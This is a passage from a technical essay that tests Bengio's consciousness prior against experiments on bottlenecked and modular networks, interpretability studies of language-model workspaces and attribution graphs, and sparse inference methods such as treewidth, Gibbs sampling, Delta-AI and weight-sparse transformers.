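*A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that comes closer to limiting the number of variables in a rule. The agent moves through an 8 × 8 grid towards a goal and must avoid cells with lava. It can turn left, turn right or step forward. It treats each cell as an object, so a situation consists of 64 objects.

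Before acting, the agent uses a learned model to simulate the consequences of possible actions. For each action it considers, an attention mechanism selects eight of the 64 objects. The model predicts how these eight will change, whether the agent will receive a reward and whether the episode will end. The agent then copies the changes back into the full set of 64 and continues the simulation from there. After a fixed number of simulated steps, it takes the first action in the most promising sequence. Zhao and colleagues point out that the bottleneck limits how many objects each simulated change can relate.

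They trained the agent on randomly generated grids that it had to cross from one side to the other. Each cell where lava was allowed had a 35% chance of containing it. For the test, they rotated the grids by 90 degrees, so that the agent had to travel between top and bottom, and varied the chance of lava from 25% to 55%. The agent did not learn any further during the test.

On grids like those it had trained on, the agent with the bottleneck did no better than an otherwise similar agent that simulated all 64 objects, or than one that did not plan. On the changed grids, it did clearly better than both at every level of difficulty. Each result is based on 20 runs. This matches Bengio's prediction that the advantage would appear when conditions change.

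In this grid world, whether a step forward is possible, fatal or successful depends only on where the agent is, which way it faces and what is in the next cell. A model that sees all 64 cells may pick up accidental relations between distant cells, such as those due to the left-to-right layout, which no longer hold when the grid is rotated. A model that sees only eight cells has less opportunity to do so. The experiment therefore shows that a bottleneck can help in a domain with sparse dependencies. Zhao and colleagues did not test it in a world where the result of a step depended on, say, 30 cells at once.

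The agent also shows how a small bottleneck can handle a large problem. The best route depends on all the lava in the way, but the agent can find it by simulating one step at a time. Only the simulation goes through the bottleneck. The part of the agent that estimates how promising a situation is still receives all 64 objects, and it transferred badly. On the changed grids, the agent did significantly better when it explored paths at random than when it followed these estimates. This fits the idea that the part with the bottleneck learned something more general, but such estimates may be harder to transfer anyway because they depend on the whole layout.

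Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the agent only in simple grid worlds and that its design can require careful tuning for new ones. Later work on planning agents that generalise includes *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

### A test with known rules

Because these networks combine several new parts, it is hard to tell which part deserves the credit. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, therefore tested modules on artificial data whose rules they had chosen themselves. In the simplest case, each example consists of two random numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the number $c$ of a rule. The correct answer is

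$$y = \alpha_c\, x_1 + \beta_c\, x_2$$

where each rule has its own $\alpha_c$ and $\beta_c$. For example, rule 1 might be $2x_1 - x_2$ and rule 2 might be $x_1 + 3x_2$. For the inputs 1 and 2, the answer is then 0 under the first rule and 7 under the second. The other kinds of data were sequences. In some, the rule determined which earlier or later items to look up and combine, and in others it determined how a hidden state changed from one step to the next.

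They compared four types of network of roughly equal size. The three modular types had as many modules as there were rules, and each network's output was a weighted sum of its modules' outputs. The three types differed in what determined the weights.

| Type | How the network weights its modules |
|---|---|
| Undivided | It has no modules, and a single network receives the inputs and the rule number |
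| Modular | It learns the weights from the inputs and the rule number |
| Modular, rule only | It learns the weights from the rule number alone |
| Correct assignment | The researchers fix the weights, so that each rule has its own module |

A large enough network of any type in this list can compute anything that the types below it can. An undivided network could therefore behave exactly like one with the correct assignment, but training may not lead it to do so.

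Mittal and colleagues used five numbers of rules, from two to 32, and five sizes of network. The networks predicted either $y$ or its sign. For each combination, they generated five sets of rules and trained five networks on each set. Altogether they trained about 20,000 networks.

Networks with the correct assignment performed best most often and learned faster. Their advantage was largest when there were many rules. With only a few, undivided networks often did as well as modular ones and sometimes better. Modular networks that had to learn the assignment usually outperformed undivided ones, but often only slightly. Those that learned it from the rule number alone did better than those that could also be distracted by the inputs.

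The learned assignments were poor. Ideally, each module handles one rule. In one of the trained networks with four modules, one module was never used and another handled two rules. Mittal and colleagues call this "collapse". One of their measures of it is

$$C = 1 - R \min_m p(m)$$

where $R$ is the number of rules, which are all equally common, and $p(m)$ is the share of the work done by module $m$. If four modules each do 25%, $C$ is 0. If one is never active, $C$ is 1. Collapse became worse as the number of rules grew, and so did the match between modules and rules. Training therefore failed to divide the work properly in just the cases where a proper division would have helped most.

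In these experiments, the modular networks kept a small advantage over undivided ones even though their modules matched the separate rules of the domain poorly. This makes the earlier successes harder to interpret, because a modular network's better performance doesn't show that its modules have discovered those rules.

Mittal and colleagues gave the networks new examples at every training step. A prior should matter least in this setting, because an assumption about the rules helps most when there are too few examples to reveal them. The small advantage of learned modules might well be larger with 500 examples. Training on new examples also means that the networks with the correct assignment can't have done better by avoiding overfitting, since there was no fixed set of examples to overfit. Their solution must have been easier to learn or have made better use of a limited number of parameters.

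The tests under changed conditions were mild, using inputs with a larger spread and sequences of a different length. Mittal and colleagues say the results were often closely related to performance under the original conditions. They didn't tune the training settings for each network, to limit the amount of computation.

A more basic limitation for the consciousness prior is that these rules act as a switch that selects one of several experts, and do not form a sparse factor graph. In the simplest case, the answer depends on both inputs and the rule number, whichever rule applies, so all four variables belong in one factor. Going from two rules to 32 gives the rule number more possible values, but the factor still has four variables. The experiment therefore tests whether networks can learn to separate different kinds of computation, but provides little evidence about whether it helps to assume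 that each computation involves few concepts.

### Changing the true graph

Studying sparse dependencies requires changing how the concepts depend on one another. *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) introduces two simulated environments for this purpose. In the "chemistry" environment, an agent changes the colour of one object, which may change the colours of others according to a causal graph the researchers specify. The network receives only images and has to predict what happens after one, five or ten actions.

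They compared three graphs. In a chain, each object influences the next. In a collider, all the other objects influence a single one. In a full graph, each object influences every later one. The table shows what this means for five objects. The largest factor contains an object and its direct causes.

| Graph | Direct links | Variables in the largest factor | Other objects that one action can affect | Outcome |
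|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider | 4 | 5 | 1 | Easiest, with modular networks and autoencoders well ahead of the rest |
| Chain | 4 | 2 | Up to 4 | Much harder, with modular networks slightly ahead |
| Full | 10 | 5 | Up to 4 | Much harder, with modular networks slightly ahead |

The autoencoder had no separate parts for different objects, yet it tied for first place on the collider. The other two types of network were a variational autoencoder, which also lacks separate parts for objects, and a graph neural network, which represents objects separately and processes every pair of them.

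The chain and the collider have the same number of links, but the chain was one of the hard graphs to learn and the collider was much easier. In Bengio's terms, the chain is sparser, because its factors have only two variables while the collider's largest has all five. Small factors therefore don't necessarily make a world easy to predict. Ke and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the length of the causal chains. In a collider, an action affects at most one other object, whereas in a chain its effects can spread to every later object.

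If modules helped because they match sparse dependencies, their advantage should have been larger in the chain than in the full graph, but Ke and colleagues describe it as slight in both. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the modular networks had no bottleneck either, so each module could take the representations of all the other objects into account.

The second environment contains blocks of different weights, and a heavier block can push a lighter one. Every pair of blocks can interact, so the causal graph is full. Networks that represent objects separately did better than undivided ones, especially with blocks they had not seen in training. With three blocks, the graph neural network did well. With five, its performance dropped sharply and the modular network was clearly the best, although the modular network's score on one measure also fell from over 90 to about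 50. Modules therefore showed a large advantage even though every pair of blocks is linked. One reason may be that a push only involves adjacent blocks, which makes the dependencies sparse at any given moment. Another may be that representing each object separately helps regardless of how many links there are.

Ke and colleagues also had agents use the learned models to move blocks into a target arrangement. With many of the models that had predicted well on the researchers' measures, the agents did only slightly better than they would have by acting at random, particularly when there were more blocks. Better prediction therefore doesn't guarantee better planning, which is what Bengio wants the prior for.

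### How to separate the explanations

The experiments so far suggest at least three reasons why a bottleneck or a set of modules might help. It might match the true rules, which involve few concepts. It might act as a regulariser, a restriction that stops a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. For example, six modules with 100 numbers each need only a sixth as many connections within the state as an undivided network with 600, and fewer connections reduce overfitting in many kinds of task. Or it might help training find a good solution, as the results with eight and ten slots suggest.

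To tell these apart, researchers would have to vary the true dependencies and the bottleneck separately. None of the experiments above did this. Goyal and colleagues varied the number of active modules or slots for a given task, while Ke and colleagues varied the true graph but not the bottleneck.

A suitable test could use simulated worlds with 30 concepts. In one world, each concept's next value would depend on two other concepts, and in further worlds on four, eight or 16. In every world, researchers would train networks that can combine two, four, eight, 16 or all 30 concepts at a time, with the same number of parameters and equal tuning effort. They would repeat this with small and large amounts of data, and test the networks in familiar conditions and after changing a few rules.

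| Why the bottleneck helps | As the true rules involve more concepts | As the training data grow |
|---|---|---|
| It matches the true rules | The best width increases with them | The gain shrinks, but a bottleneck narrower than the rules still does harm |
| It prevents overfitting | A similar gain appears whatever the rules | The gain disappears |
| It makes training easier | A similar gain appears whatever the rules | The gain remains |

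The rules in these worlds would have to be ones that can't be split into rules that each involve fewer concepts, as with the two switches that control one lamp. If the effects of 16 concepts just add up, a network can process them two at a time and keep a running total. The test must also limit the number of steps a network can take between observations, because a narrow bottleneck restricts very little if the network can process the concepts over many steps.

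Comparing networks is more informative when all their bottlenecks are wide enough for the true rules. It would prove nothing if a network that can combine only two concepts failed in a world where each rule involves 16, because it can't use the information it needs. If the benefit comes from matching the true rules, then in the world where each concept depends on two others, a network that can combine four concepts should learn from fewer examples than one that can combine all 30. That advantage should shrink in the world where each concept depends on four others.

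If the best bottleneck width followed the true rules in artificial worlds, researchers could use the same networks to study real domains. They could train them on medical records or economic data, find the width that works best on new cases, and compare it with the results from worlds with known rules. The best width would give a rough estimate of how many concepts the domain's rules involve. Until someone has shown that the best width follows the true rules, a gain from a bottleneck on real data is not evidence that the data are sparse.

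## Do large language models develop this structure without being built for it?

Researchers built bottlenecks or modules into the networks in the last section. A large language model has neither. It is a transformer trained to predict the next word of a text, and each layer can use everything the previous layers have computed. If such a network learned to work with a few concepts at a time, related by small rules, the consciousness prior would describe a structure that is useful for learning, and engineers might not need to impose it.

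In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that something like a workspace does emerge in the company's Claude models. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a small set of internal patterns, each tied to a word, that the models rely on for multi-step reasoning and for answering questions about their own processing. They mention the consciousness prior as an earlier proposal to build such a workspace into a network. Their experiments provide a lot of evidence about how many concepts the models use at once, but much less about how those concepts depend on one another.

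### From internal activity to words

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for every position in a text. Each layer reads the list and adds to it. From the final list, the network computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The lists in the middle layers hold intermediate results that nobody can interpret directly.

The Jacobian lens translates them into words by measuring how a small change in a middle layer affects what the network goes on to write. For a single text, a table of derivatives called a Jacobian describes this effect. Gurnee and colleagues average it over many texts:

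$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final list at the same or a later position $t'$. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 texts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the table that turns final lists into word scores gives one direction for each word. Moving the activity of layer $\ell$ in a word's direction makes the network more likely, on average, to produce that word now or later.

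The averaging matters because a pattern can have effects that depend on the text. For example, a pattern for "spider" raises the score of "eight" if the text contains a question about legs, but few texts do. Averaging over 1,000 texts mostly removes such effects and leaves the pattern's general tendency to lead to the word "spider".

There are more words than numbers in the list, so almost any state of the network can be written as a mixture of word directions in many different ways. The directions alone therefore don't pick out a special part of the state. Gurnee and colleagues define the "J-space" as the set of states that combine only a few word directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. An algorithm looks for the mixture of this kind closest to a given state, and the mixture it finds is the J-space part of that state.

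Sparsity is thus part of the definition, but the researchers found the number 25 by adding word directions to the mixture until another one improved the match no more than a random direction would. This happened almost immediately in the first third of the layers, and typically after about 25 directions in the middle layers. Together, these 25 or so directions explained at most 10% of the variance in the network's activity beyond what random directions explained, so most of what the network represents lies outside the J-space.

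### Swapping one concept for another

To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a network can first identify the animal as a spider. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" component for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

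A concept's pattern has a J-space part and a remainder, and either could affect the network's answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping one part at a time. In the first test, the network had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. A swap counted as a success if the new item was among the five most likely answers. The J-space part contained only 6–7% of the variance of a typical concept's pattern, but the researchers scaled all changes to the same size. The second test used 90 two-step questions like the one about the spider, and the new answer had to be the most likely one. In this test, the J-space part contained about 10–15% of the variance.

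| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the concept's pattern | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the pattern | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's word directions held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The lens selects directions by their effect on words, and the first test measures which word comes out, which makes the contrast between 59% and 5% less surprising. The two-step questions are better evidence because the swapped concept never appears in the output. The remainder has more effect on these questions, but the last row suggests that most of this effect also passes through the J-space.

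Some tasks bypass the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at every position. Doing this over a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero and made translations and summaries worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification hardly declined. Performance on arithmetic problems declined less if the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then stored the intermediate results.

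This division of labour resembles Bengio's distinction between System 1 and System 2, and the J-space resembles his small conscious state $c_t$ inside the much larger $h_t$. But the J-space isn't an attention bottleneck, because later layers can also read everything outside it, and attention can retrieve information from any earlier position. So if a network sends its flexible reasoning through a few word directions, its architecture doesn't require this.

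### Few active concepts, many connections

Having about 25 directions active at once is sparse activation, which doesn't limit how concepts depend on one another. It's possible that all 25 belong to a single factor, or that no two of them share one. A vocabulary of 100,000 words has about five billion pairs, and 25 active words form only 300 of those pairs. Different texts activate different words, so a network could in principle link every pair without ever having more than 25 words active at once.

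The 25 directions also don't amount to 25 separate ideas. Gurnee and colleagues gave the network lists of 80 words and counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 in any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any time, and only one or two in any single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly all 80 were present after the first few had been read, including those later in the list. If the list then switched to colours, the animals were soon no longer present.

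Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they suggest that the J-space may contain a single "state of mind" rather than dozens of independent contents. They first noted that 25 concepts would far exceed the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory, and they regard the later experiments with lists as support for a smaller number.

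The lists also show that activations depend on one another, since "shark" brings up "whale". This is weak evidence about how the network relates sharks to whales, because the directions for similar words overlap, so activity along one raises the readings for the others. Limited room creates further dependencies. If only three of 30 concepts can be in use at once, each depends on all the others. Colours can likewise displace animals even if no rule connects them.

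The evidence on connections is more direct. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the same change produced the right new answer to each. The right new answer came first in 76 of 192 tests with countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Failures were more common when the original concept barely appeared in the lens.

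The network's weights provide similar evidence. In the middle layers, the next processing block amplified word directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but it did not boost the output directions of individual neurons in this way. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that far more components read from and write to J-space patterns than ordinary patterns, about a hundred times as many in some parts of the network.

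Some attention heads, the units that carry information between positions, also specialise in copying word directions. In one test, researchers injected a concept into the network's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Removing the 1% of heads best at copying word directions reduced correct reports from 54% to 9%, but changed the most likely next word at only 5% of positions in ordinary text.

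In factor graph terms, this suggests that the concept has high degree, because many rules use it. Dehaene and Naccache proposed a test that gives another example. The network read a passage that implied France without naming it, and then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the earlier middle layers hardly affected its ability to name the implied country, but made it fail about five times as often at naming a different one. So the network uses the same concept, in different layers, both to name a country and to avoid naming it.

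Bengio's 2019 text allows a concept to appear in many rules, and it's hard to see how "France" could be useful otherwise. But a network in which each active concept affects thousands of components is hard to follow, even if every rule involves only a few concepts. Broad connections also don't show that the rules are this small, because each neuron responds to a weighted sum of the whole state and so can combine any number of concepts.

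Arithmetic gives the clearest sign of small rules. When the larger model Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in later and later layers. Each step seems to combine two numbers by one operation. But the problem is made of such steps, just as the two-step questions are made of two simple facts, so we can't tell from these examples whether the network also uses small rules where many concepts matter at once.

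A more basic limitation is that the lens doesn't show the relations between concepts, which are the subject of Bengio's hypothesis. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it treats the workspace as "a flat collection of independently active concept vectors". A readout may contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the network relates them.

### How much does the method build in?

The researchers looked for patterns that lead to words, so they were bound to find a workspace made of words. They discovered that these patterns also take part in reasoning that the network never writes down. Anthropic commissioned *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) from four other commentators who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long. They point out that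 the lens should be expected to find directions with large effects inside the network. These directions' broad influence could therefore partly reflect how the researchers chose them. A stricter comparison would use directions that influence later layers just as strongly but don't correspond to words.

The vocabulary also distorts the count of concepts. "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may have separate directions although they mean the same thing, which makes the count too high. The count may also be too low, because a concept such as "sheepdog" may have no direction of its own. Butlin and his co-authors add that a workspace might distinguish a dog that acts from a dog that is acted on. The lens can't show this distinction, which would matter for Bengio's hypothesis because a rule about biting has to specify who bites whom.

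They think there is strong evidence that some patterns are privileged, meaning that the network can report them and reason with them. They are less convinced that these patterns form a unified stream with shared mechanisms, in which the current contents influence what enters next. Arithmetic and creative writing, for example, might use separate and largely unrelated sets of patterns. A unified stream would be closer to global workspace theory but could be a problem for Bengio's claim that dependencies are sparse. If each new thought depended jointly on everything already active, that dependency would involve some 25 concepts instead of a few.

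Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic and call the finding a landmark, because it gives their theory a testable, mechanistic version. They are most interested in the fact that the workspace emerged during training, without anyone building it in. The J-space was there before Anthropic trained the model to act as an assistant, so learning to predict text was enough to produce it. They also list differences from the brain. A transformer passes information forward through its layers once per word, whereas loops between brain regions can sustain a thought. And in the brain, a stimulus either enters the workspace or doesn't, with little in between.

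Gurnee and colleagues tested for something similar by feeding the network mixtures of two country names. In the early layers, the network's activity shifted smoothly as the mixture changed. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the activity stayed close to the pattern for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

Most of these results come from Anthropic's models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. But Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work internally, independently reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights, according to the introduction to the commentaries.

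### How a concept becomes readable

The July study left open what brings a concept into the J-space. Mazaheri (2026) investigated this in August in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, using open-weight models, mainly Qwen3.6-27B. Each prompt contained a table that matched languages with symbols, followed by a passage in a language such as Japanese. One question was which symbol matched the passage's language. Another was whether the passage contained a question mark, which can be answered without identifying the language.

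The name of the language ranked higher in the lens readout when the network had to look up its symbol. But information about the language was never entirely absent. Even for the question about question marks, a simple linear formula applied to the activity at the position of the question could identify the passage's language, out of 20, 58% of the time. The same procedure reached about 9% on shuffled labels.

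To test whether a gate decides which concepts already at the question's position may enter the workspace, Mazaheri inserted activity there from a run with a passage in a different language. At layer 39 of 64, this moved the readout towards the other language 25 to 38 times as strongly as it did at any layer below the middle range. Most of the effect came from attention, which gathers information from elsewhere in the text. When the question was about question marks, the effect was much less concentrated, with a ratio of about 4 instead of 30 in a direct comparison. So attention brings in the language mainly when the answer requires it, though Mazaheri notes that a gate could still control how much attention brings in.

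Here the link depends on the context. With the same passage and table, the question determines how strongly the language affects what happens at the end of the prompt.

Mazaheri also found that a readout is a poor measure of what an answer depends on. Inserting the activity of three different components moved the readout towards the other language by amounts within 12% of each other, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4. Removing the language's word direction reduced the effect of a transplant on the answer by 19–46%, so at least half of the effect came from something else. A researcher who linked two concepts whenever both appeared in the lens would therefore include some links that hardly matter and miss some important ones.

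### Tracing the links on one prompt

Attribution graphs come closer to dependencies because they contain links as well as concepts. Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic introduced them in 2025. The method has three steps:

1. The researchers train a replacement for parts of the network that computes with "features", patterns that often respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. The training penalises having many features active at once.
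2. They run a single prompt, record the active features and calculate how much each contributes to every later one. To make the contributions add up, they hold fixed which positions attention looks at.
3. They prune the graph by removing the features and links that contribute little to the answer.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the simplified graph goes from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This looks like a small, strong rule of the kind Bengio describes. But the graph also contains a direct route from Dallas to Austin, which the two-step description omits.

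The graphs are much more complicated before researchers simplify them by hand. Pruning typically reduced the number of nodes by a factor of ten while keeping about 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explained, but the pruned graphs often still had hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. In a graph with 300 nodes and 20,000 links, a node has 67 incoming links on average. A feature becomes active if the sum of its inputs is large enough, so an exact factor for a feature with 67 inputs could need 68 variables, including the feature itself. The researchers made the diagrams readable by merging related features into groups. This may be justified if one concept is spread over many features, but it is also part of the reason the final diagrams have so few nodes.

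The graphs also leave much unexplained. In a small test model, the best replacement network predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. The graphs therefore contain extra nodes for the errors, and nobody knows what those nodes represent. Because the method holds attention fixed, it doesn't explain why the model attends to some words more than others, and much of what changed with the question in Mazaheri's experiments was this pattern of attention. Lindsey and his colleagues judged that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

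Even if every graph were small and complete, the model as a whole could be densely connected. The Texas features may be linked to "capital" and "Austin" on a prompt about Dallas, and to oil, cattle, elections or the border with Mexico on other prompts. Suppose a feature has 67 inputs on each prompt, and a tenth of them are new each time. After 1,000 prompts, it has had nearly 6,800 different inputs. Each graph shows only the links in use on one prompt, so it gives a lower limit on the number of links in the model. The graphs are also small partly because of the training penalty and the pruning, much as the lasso can select a few predictors when many matter.

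Ameisen and his colleagues examined connections across all contexts. Nearly all features are connected, because every feature reads from and writes to the same residual stream. Two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, but it has no effect in practice. Finding the links that matter also requires knowing which features are active together, so neither the weights nor a few traces are enough to tell how sparse the model's connections are.

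A map of a network's calculations also does not directly test the hypothesis, because Bengio's factor graph describes what a learner believes about the world, not how it computes those beliefs. A densely wired network could give correct probabilities for the sparse chain of thirty concepts. Conversely, a network that counts thirty votes with a running total needs few inputs at each step, although the result depends on every vote. What a language model states can also differ from how it computes. When a Claude model added two numbers, a task Dehaene and Naccache mention, its description of its method had little to do with how it had reached the result.

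Researchers could study a model's beliefs without examining its internals. Suppose a text states whether each of ten conditions holds, and the model gives a probability for a yes/no conclusion. Researchers could make all 55 possible changes to one or two conditions and record the log-odds of the conclusion each time. If two-variable factors are enough, the effect of changing two conditions is always the sum of their separate effects. If it isn't, as with two switches that control one lamp, some factor has to contain both conditions and the conclusion. Changing three or more conditions at once would show whether even larger factors are needed. None of the studies described here made this measurement, so there is much better evidence that language models use few concepts at a time than that they relate those concepts by small rules.

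## What is gained and lost when sparsity is built in?

An engineer can benefit from a model with sparse dependencies even if the world is only partly sparse, as long as the model leaves out little that matters. The experiments with bottlenecks and modules tested whether such designs learn better. Sparsity might also reduce the computation a model needs and make it easier for people to understand.

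### Updating a concept from its neighbours

Suppose we know every concept in the chain of thirty except the fifteenth. Neighbours have the same value 95% of the time, so each factor gives a score of 95 if its two concepts agree and 5 if they don't. If both neighbours of the fifteenth concept are true, the scores multiply to 95 × 95 = 9,025 for "true" and 5 × 5 = 25 for "false". The probability that the fifteenth concept is true is therefore 9,025 / 9,050, or 99.7%.

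The other 27 concepts don't matter, because the factors that leave out the fifteenth concept give the same score either way. In general, if $x$ and $x'$ are two combinations of values that differ only in variable $u$, then

$$\frac{P(x)}{P(x')} = \prod_{j:\, u \in S_j} \frac{f_j(x_{S_j})}{f_j(x'_{S_j})}$$

where the product covers only the factors that contain $u$. The constant $Z$, which would require a sum over a billion combinations, cancels out.

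The computation needed for such an update depends on how many factors contain the variable and how many other variables those factors include. In the chain, the update involves two factors, but if every pair of concepts shared a factor, it would involve 29. Bengio's hypothesis doesn't limit how many factors can contain a variable, so it doesn't guarantee that updates take little computation.

### Why a sparse grid can be harder than a chain

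Usually we don't know all the neighbours. For example, we might know only that the first concept in the chain is true and want the probability that the last one is true. We don't need to list the roughly 268 million combinations of the 28 concepts between them. We can calculate the probability that the second concept is true, use it to calculate the probability for the third, and so on. After 29 small steps, we find that the last concept has about a 52% chance of being true.

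Now suppose 900 concepts form a grid of 30 rows and 30 columns, each linked only to its neighbors above, below, left and right. Only 0.4% of all pairs are linked. We can still work from the top row to the bottom, but one probability per concept is no longer enough, because the concepts in a row depend on one another both through the row itself and through the rows above. We have to keep a probability for every combination of values in a row, and a row of 30 concepts has over a billion combinations.

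Treewidth measures this difficulty. To calculate it, we remove the variables one at a time, each time linking the removed variable's remaining neighbours to one another, because summing over a variable makes its neighbours directly dependent. For each order of removal, we record the most neighbours any variable has when we remove it. The treewidth is the smallest such number over all orders. It is 1 for a chain of any length and 30 for the 30 × 30 grid. For yes/no variables, each increase of one in treewidth roughly doubles the largest table that the standard exact methods need.

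A factor with ten variables forces the treewidth to be at least nine, so small factors are necessary for a low treewidth. The grid shows that they aren't sufficient, even when each concept has few links. Treewidth can also be low when a concept has many links. If one concept shares a two-variable factor with each of 29 others and there are no other links, the treewidth is 1. Some models also have shortcuts that treewidth doesn't capture, such as the model of smokers in which only the number of smokers mattered.

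Gibbs sampling is a common alternative when exact calculation takes too much computation. It starts from arbitrary values and updates one variable at a time, choosing each new value at random with the probability that the formula gives, based on the variable's neighbours. In the long run, combinations appear in proportion to their probability, but this can take a very large number of updates if the factors are strong. If all the concepts in the grid are true and each link has the same 95-to-5 factor as the chain, the odds against an interior concept becoming false at each update are $19^4$, or about 130,000, to one. The combination in which all concepts are false is just as probable as the one in which all are true, yet the sampler will hardly ever reach it. Bengio's preference for strong factors therefore makes Gibbs sampling harder.

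### Training a sampler on local pieces

*Delta-AI* (Falet, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which Bengio co-wrote, uses the formula for single-variable changes to train a neural network that draws samples directly. This approach, called amortised inference, takes a lot of computation during training but little for each sample afterwards. Earlier methods of this type, including the standard training of generative flow networks, had to choose values for all the variables before they could score a sample. With 1,000 variables, it is then hard to tell which choice was a mistake.

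The Delta-AI network samples the variables in a fixed order, each with a probability that depends on some of the earlier ones. Training changes one variable and calculates the ratio of the probabilities before and after the change, once from the factor graph and once from the network. It then reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the two ratios. For example, suppose someone dropped the ball, it is on the ground and it made a thud. Changing "thud" to "no thud" lowers the factor between the ground and the thud from 9 to 1. If the network samples the thud last, it must match this ratio by making a thud nine times as likely as silence when the ball is on the ground. The comparison doesn't involve whether anyone dropped the ball.

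Local comparisons are enough to determine the whole distribution, because changing one variable at a time can turn any combination of values into any other. If the two ratios agree at every step, the network's probabilities are proportional to the correct ones, and since both sum to one, they are equal.

Falet and colleagues tested Delta-AI on artificial ladder and grid graphs with up to 1,024 variables. It approached the correct distribution in less time than the flow networks did, even when they used the same sparse structure. On graphs with 64 and 256 variables, training Delta-AI took less time than 10,000 parallel Gibbs chains needed to produce good samples. These distributions had sharp, separate peaks, which are difficult for Gibbs sampling. The paper plots the results as curves and gives no overall figure for the speed-up.

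In a test with images of handwritten digits, the method also improved faster than the alternatives over 12 hours of training, though one older method came close. The graph linked the pixels to 164 hidden variables and contained only 8.9% of the possible links, but most of the missing links involved pixels. The hidden variables, which are the closest thing to concepts in this model, had about 60% of the possible links among them. The experiment therefore shows that local training can work well when hidden variables are fairly densely linked, but it provides little evidence about the benefit of sparse links among concepts.

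The method doesn't remove the problem of loops. To choose values for a grid's variables one after another without losing any dependencies, the network has to account for extra links like those we added to calculate the treewidth. A neural network with 30 inputs can replace a table with a billion entries, but only approximately. Falet and colleagues acknowledge that training becomes less efficient when these extra links give variables very many neighbours. They also assume that the graph is known, whereas the kind of learner Bengio describes would have to discover it.

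### Language models with mostly zero weights

The best evidence on how sparsity affects our understanding of a network comes from networks with few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers to predict Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. A weight is the strength of one connection, so a zero weight means no connection. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every table of weights and set the others to zero. Over the first half of training, they reduced the share they kept from all the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed at most a quarter of the units at each point to be active at once.

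To test whether this made the networks simpler, they wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each. In one, the network has to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it with every other unit fixed at its average activity. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They counted the connections in this part, which they call a circuit, and averaged the counts over the tasks.

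The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact severely reduced performance on its task, so the network did not have a second way of doing it.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Gao and colleagues checked their explanations of the circuits by changing the activity of individual units.

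Another circuit controls whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the network treat a nested list as a flat one. The whole network made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than the circuit's small size, because nobody had built the failure into the task.

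Gao and colleagues found that, in a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. They report that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of comparable ability, both to train and to run.

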